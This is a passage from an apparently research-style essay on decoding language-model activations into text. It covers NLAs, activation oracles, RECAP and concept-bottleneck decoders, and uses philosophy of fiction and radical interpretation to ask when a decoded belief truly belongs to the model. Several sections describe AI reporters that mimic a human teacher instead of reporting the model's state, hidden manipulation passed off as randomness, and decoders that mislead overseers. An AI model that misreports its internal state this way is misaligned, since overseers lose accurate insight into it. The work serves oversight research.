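| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 74.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 82.4 | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 73.6 | 69.6 |

Most claims were still unsupported, and behaviour became harder to predict for two of the three models. False claims increase during training in a standard NLA, and the new reward mainly prevented that increase. Because the reward never uses the source text, it could in principle also improve claims about the model's reasoning, but the check for false claims covered only those that could be tested against the text. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that better reconstruction does not guarantee that the text supports the claims or that they describe the model's mechanism faithfully.

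### Rewarding agreement with the text

A more direct remedy is to add a fact check to the reward. In a 2026 trial on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the NLA was rewarded partly for the share of its descriptions' names, numbers and similar details that also appeared in the source text. This share rose from 12% to 42% over 800 training steps, while the fraction of variance explained barely changed (0.413 to 0.419).

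The trial also suggests why false details persist. Replacing all of them at once reduced the fraction of variance explained by 0.219, compared with 0.072 for replacing the general topics and style. Dingeto found that the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of the specific claims made by a released NLA, although that test probably misses many. The results are compatible because Dingeto changed one claim at a time, and details may matter a great deal together even if no single one does.

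*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. One model rebuilds the source text from a single activation without seeing any question. A second model, given the rebuilt text but not the activation, answers the questions. Researchers can then check whether an answer came from the rebuilt text or from the second model's own knowledge.

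The researchers then improved the first model through preference training. They sampled eight versions of each text, scored each version on how well it preserved the original's gist, details, and names and numbers, and trained the model to favour high-scoring versions over low-scoring ones. With a small model reading activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the overall score rose from 0.389 to 0.624, compared with 0.492 for the best earlier decoder.

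They also tested the method on one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a type of text absent from its training:

| Method | Invents a patient name | Gives the right name | Gives the right age, within two years | Gives the right sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 99% | 1% | 33% | 99% |
| Rebuilt text, before preference training | 6% | 0% | 49% | 96% |
| Rebuilt text, after preference training | 10% | 3% | 27% | 70% |
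| Answering without any context | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

The method invents far fewer names, but it hardly ever finds the right one. The two-step design is a likely explanation for the low rate of invention, since a rebuilt text may contain no name for the second model to report, whereas the oracle answers every question about a name. Preference training cannot be the reason, because the rate was already low before it. That training made the model worse at conveying age and sex, and the share of texts in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repetitions rose from below 1% to 28%.

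Rewards based on the source text also train a decoder to stop where the text stops, and so to leave out the system's own inferences. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represented Texas, although the question never mentioned Texas. A decoder that reported "Texas" would be right about the model, but a check for matching names would count the word as an error.

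### Training the system to be readable

Dingeto's own solution is to train the system rather than the decoder. The method, RECAP, attaches linear probes to a language model during training and adds their errors to its loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + *w* × probe loss.

The developers choose in advance which content the probes must predict, and the model learns to keep that content in a form a linear probe can read. Dingeto then discards these probes and tests the model with new ones, in case the model and the original probes have adapted to each other.

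In the artificial worlds, new verbalizers trained on such models stated the chosen content correctly almost every time and developed no codes. The model's language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, 44% of the words the verbalizer stated occurred in the preceding text, compared with 6% without RECAP.

Probes remained more reliable on Pythia. Dingeto found that a new probe scored the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones 96% of the time with RECAP, against 82% without it. In another test, an adversary replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. This removed about 87% of the score's penalty for false words, but the probe still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time with RECAP, while it did no better than chance without it.

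Making 64 words readable caused no clearly measurable increase in Pythia's loss, but making 512 words readable raised it by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. The content becomes less readable within a few hundred steps of further training unless developers keep the probes attached.

RECAP covers only content that developers chose in advance, and in these experiments that content came from the text. It also doesn't establish that the model uses what it stores. In Dingeto's tests, replacing the activation hardly affected the model's behaviour. If developers applied RECAP to Network C and chose "who opened the door" as the content, C might learn to store "Ana" where the probe can find it and still not send her a reminder. The decoder would then correctly report what C stores but still mislead an overseer about what C will do.

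### Taking the answers from the system's behaviour

A decoder can learn to report the system's own beliefs only if its training labels depend on what the system does. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) created such labels by asking a language model several questions about a user, such as whether the user was married. They kept a conversation only if the model's answers consistently revealed one assumption, which they then used as the correct answer for the decoder.

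Their decoder also has a narrow bottleneck. An encoder scores each activation from Llama 3.1 8B against 32,768 learned concepts and passes on only the 16 strongest. A language model then receives these concepts and a question, but not the activation itself. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. It is also a linear layer, so it can do little reasoning of its own. The waterfall argument supports this kind of limit, but the language model that receives the concepts doesn't have it.

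A person can inspect the concepts behind an answer. In one case, the decoder had to report what gender the model assumed a user was. The right answer was male, and the relevant concepts included the names Jeff and Luis. Going from those names to "male" is an inference by the decoder, which the bottleneck makes visible but does not prevent. In another case, a model refused a harmful request and mentioned the user's safety, while the decoder mentioned legal liability. Concepts related to liability were active, which supports the decoder's answer, but they may not have influenced the refusal.

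With enough training, the decoder was about as accurate on user assumptions as LatentQA, a similar decoder without the bottleneck. Both had to report assumptions about gender and age, which their training questions did not cover. However, the bottleneck reduced performance on some more complex tasks.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) took the answers to training questions from a model's later reasoning. Another language model split a written chain of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Bauer and colleagues suspect that older training questions often asked for information that the activations did not contain, and so may have taught oracles to guess.

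The new questions, together with better choices of layers and other changes, raised the oracle's score for avoiding invented details from 68.8% to 84.6%. Its overall score, adjusted for chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The oracle still often invented details.

These labels come closer to the system's reasoning than any text-based check, but a model that writes "so it must be Ana" fifty words after the split may not have reached that conclusion by the split. The oracle starts as a copy of the model, so it might continue the reasoning itself and arrive at the same answer. Training would reward this as though the oracle had read the conclusion from the activation. In the door example, the oracle would learn to report conclusions that Network B has not yet drawn.

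*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) applies a stricter behavioural standard to models that explain their own decisions. It rewards an explanation for mentioning factors that influenced the decision and for omitting factors that did not. The same reward could in principle be used to train a decoder, which would then lose credit for giving a plausible reason that the system never used. Researchers would have to establish whether each factor influenced the decision, which is harder for an internal conclusion than for a detail in the input.

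### Learning when to give no answer

Few of these methods teach a decoder that the system may have no view. Huang and colleagues offer "none of the above" as an answer, but their filter removes conversations in which the model's assumptions are unclear. Those conversations might have been good examples of when to choose that answer.

Researchers can instead discard doubtful answers afterwards. In a test with secret words, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept one only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of questions still had an answer. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp found that when an auditor can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one separates right answers from wrong ones better than the other methods they tried. Neither approach catches the decoder's confident guesses, such as Ana for Network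 D.

Teaching a decoder to give no answer requires examples in which the system demonstrably lacks the information. Dingeto's artificial worlds contain such examples, because the model has no access to the value of a slot it has not yet read. Dingeto used these slots to test verbalizers, but they could also serve as training examples with "not represented" as the right answer. They might teach a decoder to leave Ana out of its report on D, but they would help less with Network C, which does have the information.

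## Why are the criteria hard to state without understanding the system?

Before developers can train a decoder on examples in which the system lacks a belief, somebody has to decide which examples qualify. A general rule about which conclusions belong to a system would make this much easier. The creative interpretation challenge starts from the idea that people already know such a rule for books and films, because they can tell a careful reader's inferences from the inventions of a student who skipped chapters. If so, developers could try to adapt the rule to networks, but philosophers have been trying to state it since the 1970s and still disagree.

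### What a story implies beyond its text

Arthur Conan Doyle never mentions Sherlock Holmes's liver, but readers assume that Holmes has one. In *Truth in fiction*, Lewis (1978) proposed a way to determine such unstated truths. He considered the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact, and proposed that whatever is true in all of those that differ least from our own world is true in the story. In a second version, the worlds must instead be closest to what the author's community believed.

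In 1990 Kendall Walton described two similar rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) compares with Lewis's. Both start from the story's primary truths, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, which are evident in the work itself:

- Under the Reality Principle, a further statement *q* is true in the story if and only if *q* would be true if *p*₁ to *p*ₙ were.
- Under the Mutual Belief Principle, *q* is true in the story if and only if people in the society it came from openly shared the belief that *q* would be true if *p*₁ to *p*ₙ were.

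The Reality Principle implies that Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, because Baker Street really is nearer to Paddington. But it also adds facts that have nothing to do with the story. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at the Battle of Austerlitz, the principle implies that he did in the Holmes stories too.

The Reality Principle can even imply that Sherlock Holmes got a case wrong. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band," Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by a bell rope, and many readers take the snake to be a Russell's viper. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) quotes the zoologist Carl Gans, who pointed out in 1970 that this viper is not a constrictor and so cannot make the movements needed to climb a rope.

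The Mutual Belief Principle avoids this result, because Doyle's readers did not believe that the snake was unable to climb. It also works for a story about bold sailors from a society that believes the earth is flat. The audience can fear that the sailors will fall off the edge of the world even if the storyteller never mentions it. But the principle also implies that God exists in every Victorian novel that never raises the question, because Victorian society openly believed in God.

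Neither principle seems to explain why the zombies in a traditional zombie film cannot run. Viewers know this from other zombie films.

| Statement | Reality Principle | Mutual Belief Principle | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes lives nearer to Paddington than to Waterloo | True | True | True |
| Holmes solved the case of the snake | False | True | True |
| The flat-earth sailors could fall off the edge | False | True | True |
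| God exists in a novel that never raises the question | True only if God exists | True | Left open |
| The zombies cannot run | No clear answer | No clear answer | True |

Walton concluded that the principles are only rules of thumb. In *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*, Friend agrees that readers' practice is too unsystematic for one finite rule to capture, but proposes the default that everything true in reality is also true in the story unless something about the work excludes it. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, intelligent mice created the earth as a computer. This excludes many facts about how planets form, but readers can still use ordinary human psychology to explain the characters' behaviour.

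*Fictional truth* defends the Reality Principle by counting everything the author communicates as a primary truth, including what the author only implies. Near the end of Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent*, a newspaper headline reports that a woman passenger on a cross-Channel boat has killed herself. A real headline like this could be about anyone, but readers conclude that the woman was Mrs Verloc because they reason that Conrad would have had no other purpose in mentioning the headline.

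Readers are much better at making such inferences than philosophers are at stating the rule. Friend describes a 1992 experiment in which people read about Tom, who steals money from the shop where his friend Joe works and later learns that Joe was fired over it. They then read a sentence about Tom's guilt faster than one about his pride. A later experiment found the same pattern in people with weak and strong reading skills. So people know how to interpret stories, but this is a skill, like riding a bicycle, and it doesn't give developers a rule to apply to a network.

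### What readers rely on

The inference about Mrs Verloc depends on an author who chose what to include and expected readers to see why. Nobody chose a network's activations to tell a reader something. The SmartVault's predictor may represent a screen in front of the camera only because the screen affects the footage. But a language-model decoder learned to interpret text that people wrote for readers. In a novel, a screen in front of a security camera would suggest that a theft is coming, and the decoder may interpret the predictor's state the same way.

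Readers also rely on conventions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, Lewis saw conventions as regularities in action that solve coordination problems. They need no explicit agreement and can persist because everyone benefits from them. Film-makers and audiences can coordinate this way on zombies being slow. In postscripts to *Truth in Fiction*, Lewis allows that readers can learn that a dragon breathes fire partly from other stories in the same game of make-believe. A decoder does something similar when it fills in Ana's name for Network D from what usually happens at that door, but D is not part of any such game.

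A network contains something like conventions between its layers. Training adjusts the layers together, so a later layer comes to treat a certain pattern from an earlier layer as a sign of a screen, and changing only one of the two layers would usually increase the loss. But ordinary training doesn't reward the network for using patterns that an outside reader could understand.

Finally, readers share background beliefs with the author, or can find out what the author's society believed. A language model trained on human writing probably shares many of its users' background beliefs, but a network trained only on camera footage may share very few. To apply the Mutual Belief Principle to a network, a decoder would have to use the network's background beliefs, which are among the things decoding is meant to discover.

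### Stored contents that are not beliefs

A decoder that makes only valid inferences can still reach wrong conclusions if it starts from the wrong premises. A network may represent many things that it doesn't rely on as facts, and the problem of distinguishing these from its beliefs has been called the right representation challenge.

Suppose a guard in the SmartVault has hidden the diamond in a drawer and put a glass copy on the pedestal. A thief puts the copy in a bag and drives across the border. To predict what the thief will do, the predictor represents the thief's beliefs, including "the diamond is in the bag." It also represents the bag as abroad. A decoder that mistakes the thief's belief for the predictor's own will infer that the diamond is abroad. The inference is valid, but the predictor believes the diamond is in the drawer.

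Training may not correct this error. If thieves in the training situations are rarely fooled, their beliefs about the diamond will nearly always match the predictor's. The match would be closer if the predictor modelled a highly intelligent observer with access to the same sensors. The predictor may also model what its owner will conclude from the footage. A reporter that read this content would be translating something the predictor represents, but it would give the same answers as a human simulator.

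Novels present a similar difficulty. Jane Austen often gives a character's thoughts in the narrator's voice, without "he thought" or quotation marks. In *Emma*, readers can tell from the surrounding sentences and the tone that "there would be poor Emma in the carriage behind" is a character's worry, but nobody knows in general how a network marks an idea as someone else's opinion.

A system may also represent something without believing it. Chalmers points out that a system that represents a group of people as unsuccessful might believe this, want it to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument. These attitudes have very different consequences. A decoder that labels a supposition as a belief may also label everything the system infers from it as a belief.

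Another possibility is that different parts of a network hold different views. Suppose a network has three parts, all of which accept that only Ana and Ben have keys:

| Part | Someone used a key | Ben is abroad | Therefore Ana opened the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | Not established |
| Third | No, someone forced the lock | Yes | Not established |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Not established |

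A decoder that takes the majority view on each premise will report that the network believes Ana opened the door, although only one part of the network has reached that conclusion. The network will remind nobody if its parts vote on whom to remind, but it will remind Ana if they vote on each premise and it reasons from the results. The same stored views can therefore make the decoder's report right or wrong, depending on how the network combines them.

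A decoder might read one part of the network that usually agrees with the final decision, instead of combining the views of the network's parts. In 2022, one could often predict what the evenly divided US Senate would do by asking Senator Joe Manchin. This worked only while the split lasted, and a decoder's shortcut could likewise fail once the parts of the network disagree in a new way.

### Rules of inference that belong to the system

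A decoder can identify a network's premises correctly and still not know what the network infers from them. Suppose two networks both record that only Ana and Ben have keys to a door, and on Monday both record that Ben is abroad. On Friday, they record that somebody has opened the door with a key. One network keeps each entry until it receives a correction, so it concludes that Ana opened the door. The other ignores entries more than three days old, so it reaches no conclusion. Since their records are identical, a decoder would need to know how each network treats old entries to report correctly on both.

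This makes the problem circular. Researchers could discover a network's rules by seeing which conclusions it draws from which premises, but they would first need to be able to read its conclusions. Observing behaviour partly solves this, because researchers can see who receives a reminder without reading any activations. But they can test only rules that affect observable behaviour, and they can't assume that a rule for doors also applies to parcels.

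Contradictions make the choice of rule especially important. Doyle sometimes gives Dr Watson's old war wound as being in the leg and sometimes in the shoulder. If everything that follows logically from the text were true in the story, everything would be true in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two methods that Lewis proposed for such stories:

- The method of intersection corrects the story in each of the smallest ways that make it consistent, and counts as true only what all the corrected versions have in common. Watson has a wound, but it isn't true in the story that it is in his leg or that it is in his shoulder.
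- The method of union counts as true whatever is true in at least one consistent part of the story. Both locations are then true in the story, but a reader may not combine them into a contradiction.

Suppose a network stores "Ben is abroad" in one place and "Ben is at home" in another. If it uses the first entry to decide who opened the door and the second to order Ben's lunch, the method of union describes it well. If it compares the entries and leaves Ben's location undecided, the method of intersection describes it better. The right method for a network depends on which contents it actually brings together, whereas a literary critic may choose whichever method makes better sense of the story.

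### Concepts that do not match

A system's concepts may also differ from those of the people asking the questions. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions using unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through society, without ever considering what any individual believes or wants. In theory, one could use those principles to make predictions about individuals. But a decoder that reported what the AI believed about a particular person would have done much of the inference itself.

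In another of their examples, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its overseers think miasma, a kind of bad air, causes it. Ten people fall ill at a party, and the overseers ask whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say yes if the cause was flu, because something real produces the pattern of illness that the overseers attribute to miasma. If someone poisoned everyone on the guest list, the AI should say no, even if the overseers would again suspect miasma.

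This translation may be the best one available, but reasoning from it is risky. Overseers who hear that miasma was present might infer that carrying sweet-smelling flowers would help, which the AI does not believe. A decoder that shares the overseers' concept of miasma could make the same inference and report the conclusion as another of the AI's beliefs.

In the third case, an AI represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks it whether a chair is the same one they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI may have no concept of a chair that persists, but Christiano and colleagues think it should answer yes if nothing unusual has happened. But suppose somebody had replaced the chair with one chosen to look identical. It would then be clearly wrong to answer that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That answer would be just as wrong if somebody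 had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, even though people may disagree about whether the result is the same chair.

So the word "same" may have no exact equivalent in the AI's state, but there can still be a clear reason the chair looks the same. A decoder might do better to report that reason than to translate every word. But it would have to find the reason in the AI's state, not guess it from context. An ordinary chair usually looks the same because nobody has touched it, so a decoder that guesses will give that reassuring explanation even when it is wrong.

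Sometimes the system makes distinctions that people do not. In 1763, nobody knew that "jade" named two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a predictor with both concepts expected the owner's jadeite to turn into nephrite. If the owner asked in 1763 whether the jade was still in the vault, "yes" would be correct but would omit a change that could matter. A decoder could warn that its answer leaves out a distinction the owner has no word for. This would be honest, but if the predictor were far ahead of human science, the warning might apply to so many answers that the owner could not act on it.

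Smaller mismatches may exist in current language models. Chalmers notes that the facts researchers locate in these models can seem to depend on particular words rather than concepts, so that "cheese" and "fromage" work quite separately. A decoder whose output describes what such a model believes about cheese may have merged two contents that the model never connects.

### Many mappings fit the same answers

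Many decoders can fit the same training answers yet interpret the system's state differently. Suppose a predictor's state consists of ten units, each on or off, so it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. Developers label 1,000 of these states with the correct answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" That leaves 24 unlabelled states, so 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, different decoders agree with every label. For any unlabelled state, half of those decoders answer yes. Real networks have far more possible states, and developers can label only a tiny fraction of them.

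One could require a decoder to give each word a fixed meaning in terms of the network's state, but this isn't enough either. Suppose a network has two entries for people, each with some marks:

| In the network | Intended mapping | Swapped mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 17 | Ana | Ben |
| Entry 42 | Ben | Ana |
| Mark P, on entry 17 | Is in the country | Is abroad |
| Mark Q, on entry 42 | Is abroad | Is in the country |
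| Mark R, on entry 17 | Opened the door | Opened the door |

The training answers are "Ana is in the country" and "Ben is abroad." Both mappings make both answers true. When entry 17 later receives mark R, the intended mapping yields "Ana opened the door," and the swapped mapping yields "Ben opened the door."

Adding the training answer that Ana opened the door would rule out this swapped mapping, but not a variant that interprets mark R as "did not open the door." Hilary Putnam showed in 1981 that one can reinterpret the words of a whole language without changing whether any sentence is true. Such a complete reinterpretation would do little harm to an overseer who only reads the decoder's sentences. The danger comes from mappings that agree with the intended one only on the sentences checked in training.

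A reporter could even choose its mapping to fit an answer it already had. It would first predict what its human teacher would say, then search for an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes this answer true. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and logicians have general methods for constructing one. Such a reporter would be translating in a formal sense, but it would give the same answers as the human simulator. It would use the predictor's state only as material for building the interpretation, as the unrestricted alignment maps did in the non-linear representation dilemma.

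Training could penalize complicated mappings, but the honest mapping can be the more complicated one, as in the Game of Life example. Researchers could also use the network's history. If entry 42 first appeared when the network began to receive messages about Ben, that is a reason to think it stands for Ben. Similarly, the name "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers learned the name from earlier ones. But no one assigns meanings to the parts of a network in this way, and further training may change what a part does.

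### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Philosophers studied a similar problem in people long before anyone tried to decode language models. In 1973 Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could understand a speaker without knowing anything in advance about the speaker's beliefs or language, a problem he called radical interpretation. In a 1974 reply, David Lewis asked how to determine what an imagined person, Karl, believes, wants and means from the physical facts about him.

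Chalmers explains that in Davidson's version the interpreter may use only behaviour, while in Lewis's the interpreter may also use everything that happens inside Karl's body. Chalmers adds a third version for AI, in which the interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Nobody will ever have all the physical facts about Karl, but researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about a network. They therefore mainly lack a way to infer beliefs from those facts.

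Belief and meaning are hard to separate even with plenty of evidence. If someone points at a fox and says "dog," they may believe the animal is a dog or use the word "dog" for foxes. Davidson's answer was the principle of charity, which is to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. In the example of the two entries, charity counts against the swapped mapping, under which the network believes that Ben opened the door while he was abroad.

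But the same principle could seem to permit attributing beliefs that a network lacks. Network C stores enough to conclude that Ana opened the door, and it would be more reasonable if it did. A charitable interpreter may therefore attribute that conclusion to C, although C never draws it. If the interpreter also believes that Ana opened the door in Network D's building, a simple rule of maximizing agreement between interpreter and network would favour attributing that belief to D.

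Lewis's version of charity handles D better. Under it, interpreters should attribute to Karl the beliefs he ought to have given his own evidence and training. D has no evidence about Ana, so they would not attribute the belief to D. They would still lean towards attributing the conclusion to C, which has the evidence and ought to draw it. Richard Grandy suggested in 1973 that interpreters should instead look for a pattern of beliefs and desires like their own, including the mistakes they would make in the speaker's place. This works better for people than for networks, which make mistakes that few people would, such as the reversal curse.

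Charity is easier to defend as a way to choose among complete mappings than as a reason to add individual beliefs. An interpreter can use it to decide that entry 17 stands for Ana, then require separate evidence that the network has concluded anything about her. Even this limited use is a problem in safety work, because Lewis's principle also favours interpretations on which Karl wants what he ought to want. Overseers often decode a system because they aren't sure its goals are good, so they can't assume good goals when they choose how to interpret it.

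### What makes a state represent one thing rather than another

A theory of content explains what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another, so having one would let interpreters rely less on charity. Chalmers divides the main theories by whether they emphasize information or use. On information-based theories, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those in which the system evolved or was trained. For example, certain neurons would represent edges because they fire when an edge is present. On use-based theories, a state represents whatever the system's later processing and behaviour are directed at.

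These theories have trouble with the distinction that matters in the SmartVault. Suppose the predictor has a feature that was active in training whenever the diamond was on its pedestal. If the diamond was also visible on camera every time, the feature correlates equally well with a safe diamond and with a diamond that looks safe. Looking at how the predictor uses the feature may not show which of the two it represents either, if the predictor uses it only to predict the footage. Requiring the predictor to also predict the reading of a scale under the pedestal would help, because a picture of a diamond in front of the camera would not affect the scale.

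Whether an inferred belief counts as representing a fact also depends on how one tests for correlation. Suppose a predictor sees somebody push the first domino in a long row and infers that the last one will fall. Its expectation is a good sign that the last domino will fall, but it would expect the same if somebody secretly held that domino in place. If representing a fact requires a state that would change whenever someone changed the fact, the predictor does not represent the last domino's fall, even though it inferred this from good evidence. It does represent the fall if a reliable statistical connection is enough.

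Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither kind of theory is complete. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Theories based on use work better for these concepts but often leave several interpretations open. Theories increasingly combine the two, and Chalmers thinks partial theories, limited to certain systems or attitudes, are probably possible even if a complete one is not. This is encouraging for researchers who want to interpret particular features, but no existing theory is enough to confirm every belief a decoder might infer.

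### Asking only questions with clear answers

One reply is that overseers don't need to resolve every difficult case. Christiano and colleagues aim mainly for what they call narrow elicitation, which means getting answers only to questions that people already understand, and only when the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was happening. They think this may be enough for safety. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so an AI doesn't need to classify borderline cases correctly.

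Christiano and colleagues use examples to show what they would require of an AI's answers. If an AI creates a strawberry from scratch, it does not need to decide whether the result counts as a real strawberry, but people should be able to learn that it did not grow on a plant. In another example, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "seven" because tiny machines in his brain influenced a neuron. They would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since people have no better one for ordinary random choices. If the machines had instead replaced Bob's memory and made him say that Paris is the capital of France, explaining his answer by what he learned at school would be clearly wrong.

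Narrow elicitation removes much of the difficulty about concepts. The miasma case no longer matters, because the overseers' concept is too vague for them to ask a clear question. But the method also misses some dangers. For instance, an answer that counts as ordinary randomness may hide a plan to influence people in ways they don't understand. Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with such manipulation separately, but say they don't yet know whether their approach will work.

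For overreach, though, a clear question about the world may still be unclear as a question about the system. Whether Ana opened the door has a definite answer, but whether Network B believes that she did depends on whether a belief has to exist before a task requires it. Restricting the subject matter to doors and diamonds doesn't settle this, so overseers would also have to ask narrower questions about the system, such as whether B would send Ana a reminder.

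### Developing the criteria along the way

Christiano and colleagues do not expect a formal definition of the problem until somebody solves it. Until then, they rely on human judgment, which is better suited to rejecting a training method that plainly fails than to certifying one that works. A decoder that passes every clear case may still overreach in the unclear ones, where people have no agreed standard for judging it.

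Partial understanding of the system can make more cases clear. Chalmers describes a 2024 method that uses separate probes to find names and countries in a language model's state, then another probe to determine which name belongs with which country, so it can recover a content such as "Greg lives in Italy." Suppose a decoder finds only that Ana, Ben and being abroad are active in a network. It has to guess who is abroad, and may choose whoever travels more. If it can also read the connection between Ben and being abroad, it no longer needs to guess, which removes one source of overreach. It still has to establish whether the network believes that Ben is abroad or merely represents it.

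Researchers might also start early in training, when a network's concepts may be simpler, and track how each one changes. They could train a reporter to imitate interpretability experts, who would label parts of the network by studying how those parts work rather than by looking at the footage. This would encourage the reporter to use the network's structure. However, the reporter would also learn any mistakes the experts consistently make, and the experts' methods may stop working if the network suddenly reorganizes its concepts.

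Researchers could also calibrate decoders on systems whose beliefs they have planted, such as the models trained on pairs of invented facts. When these models don't write out their reasoning, those that learned the two facts from separate documents could serve as real examples of Network C, and those that learned both from one document could serve as examples of a network that draws the conclusion. If a decoder reported the conclusion equally often for both groups, it would be adding the conclusion for the models that never draw it.

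This would provide the missing examples of premises without a conclusion. But a decoder that succeeds on planted beliefs may fail on others. In the experiments with implanted facts, probes could distinguish some implanted facts from genuine beliefs, so a decoder might learn to recognize signs of planting. Calibration also doesn't replace a criterion. When researchers use a model's failure to answer as evidence that it lacks the conclusion, they have already defined belief by what the model can do.

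### When there may be no fact to find

Some of these questions may have no answer. W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that two ways of translating a language could conflict and still both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them right. If the same is true of a network, researchers could know everything about its computation and still have no factual basis for choosing between two conflicting reports of its beliefs.

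Readers accept gaps of this kind in fiction. Friend points out that Jonathan Swift apparently never specifies the colour of Gulliver's eyes, so readers may imagine them as blue or brown, but neither colour is true in the story. A decoder could treat some beliefs in the same way. Suppose a network has B's premises, but in only six out of ten runs does it infer that Ana opened the door. There may be no fact about whether it already believes this before a run begins. If there isn't, a decoder that answered either yes or no would be mistaken, as would a reader who insisted on an eye colour.

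Even so, the network's behaviour can be definite. It sends Ana a reminder in about six runs out of ten, and an overseer can use that figure without deciding whether to call the underlying state a belief.

However, there may be a fact even when a decoder fails to find one. The first linear probes largely failed to decode the board state from the Othello model, although the model represented it.
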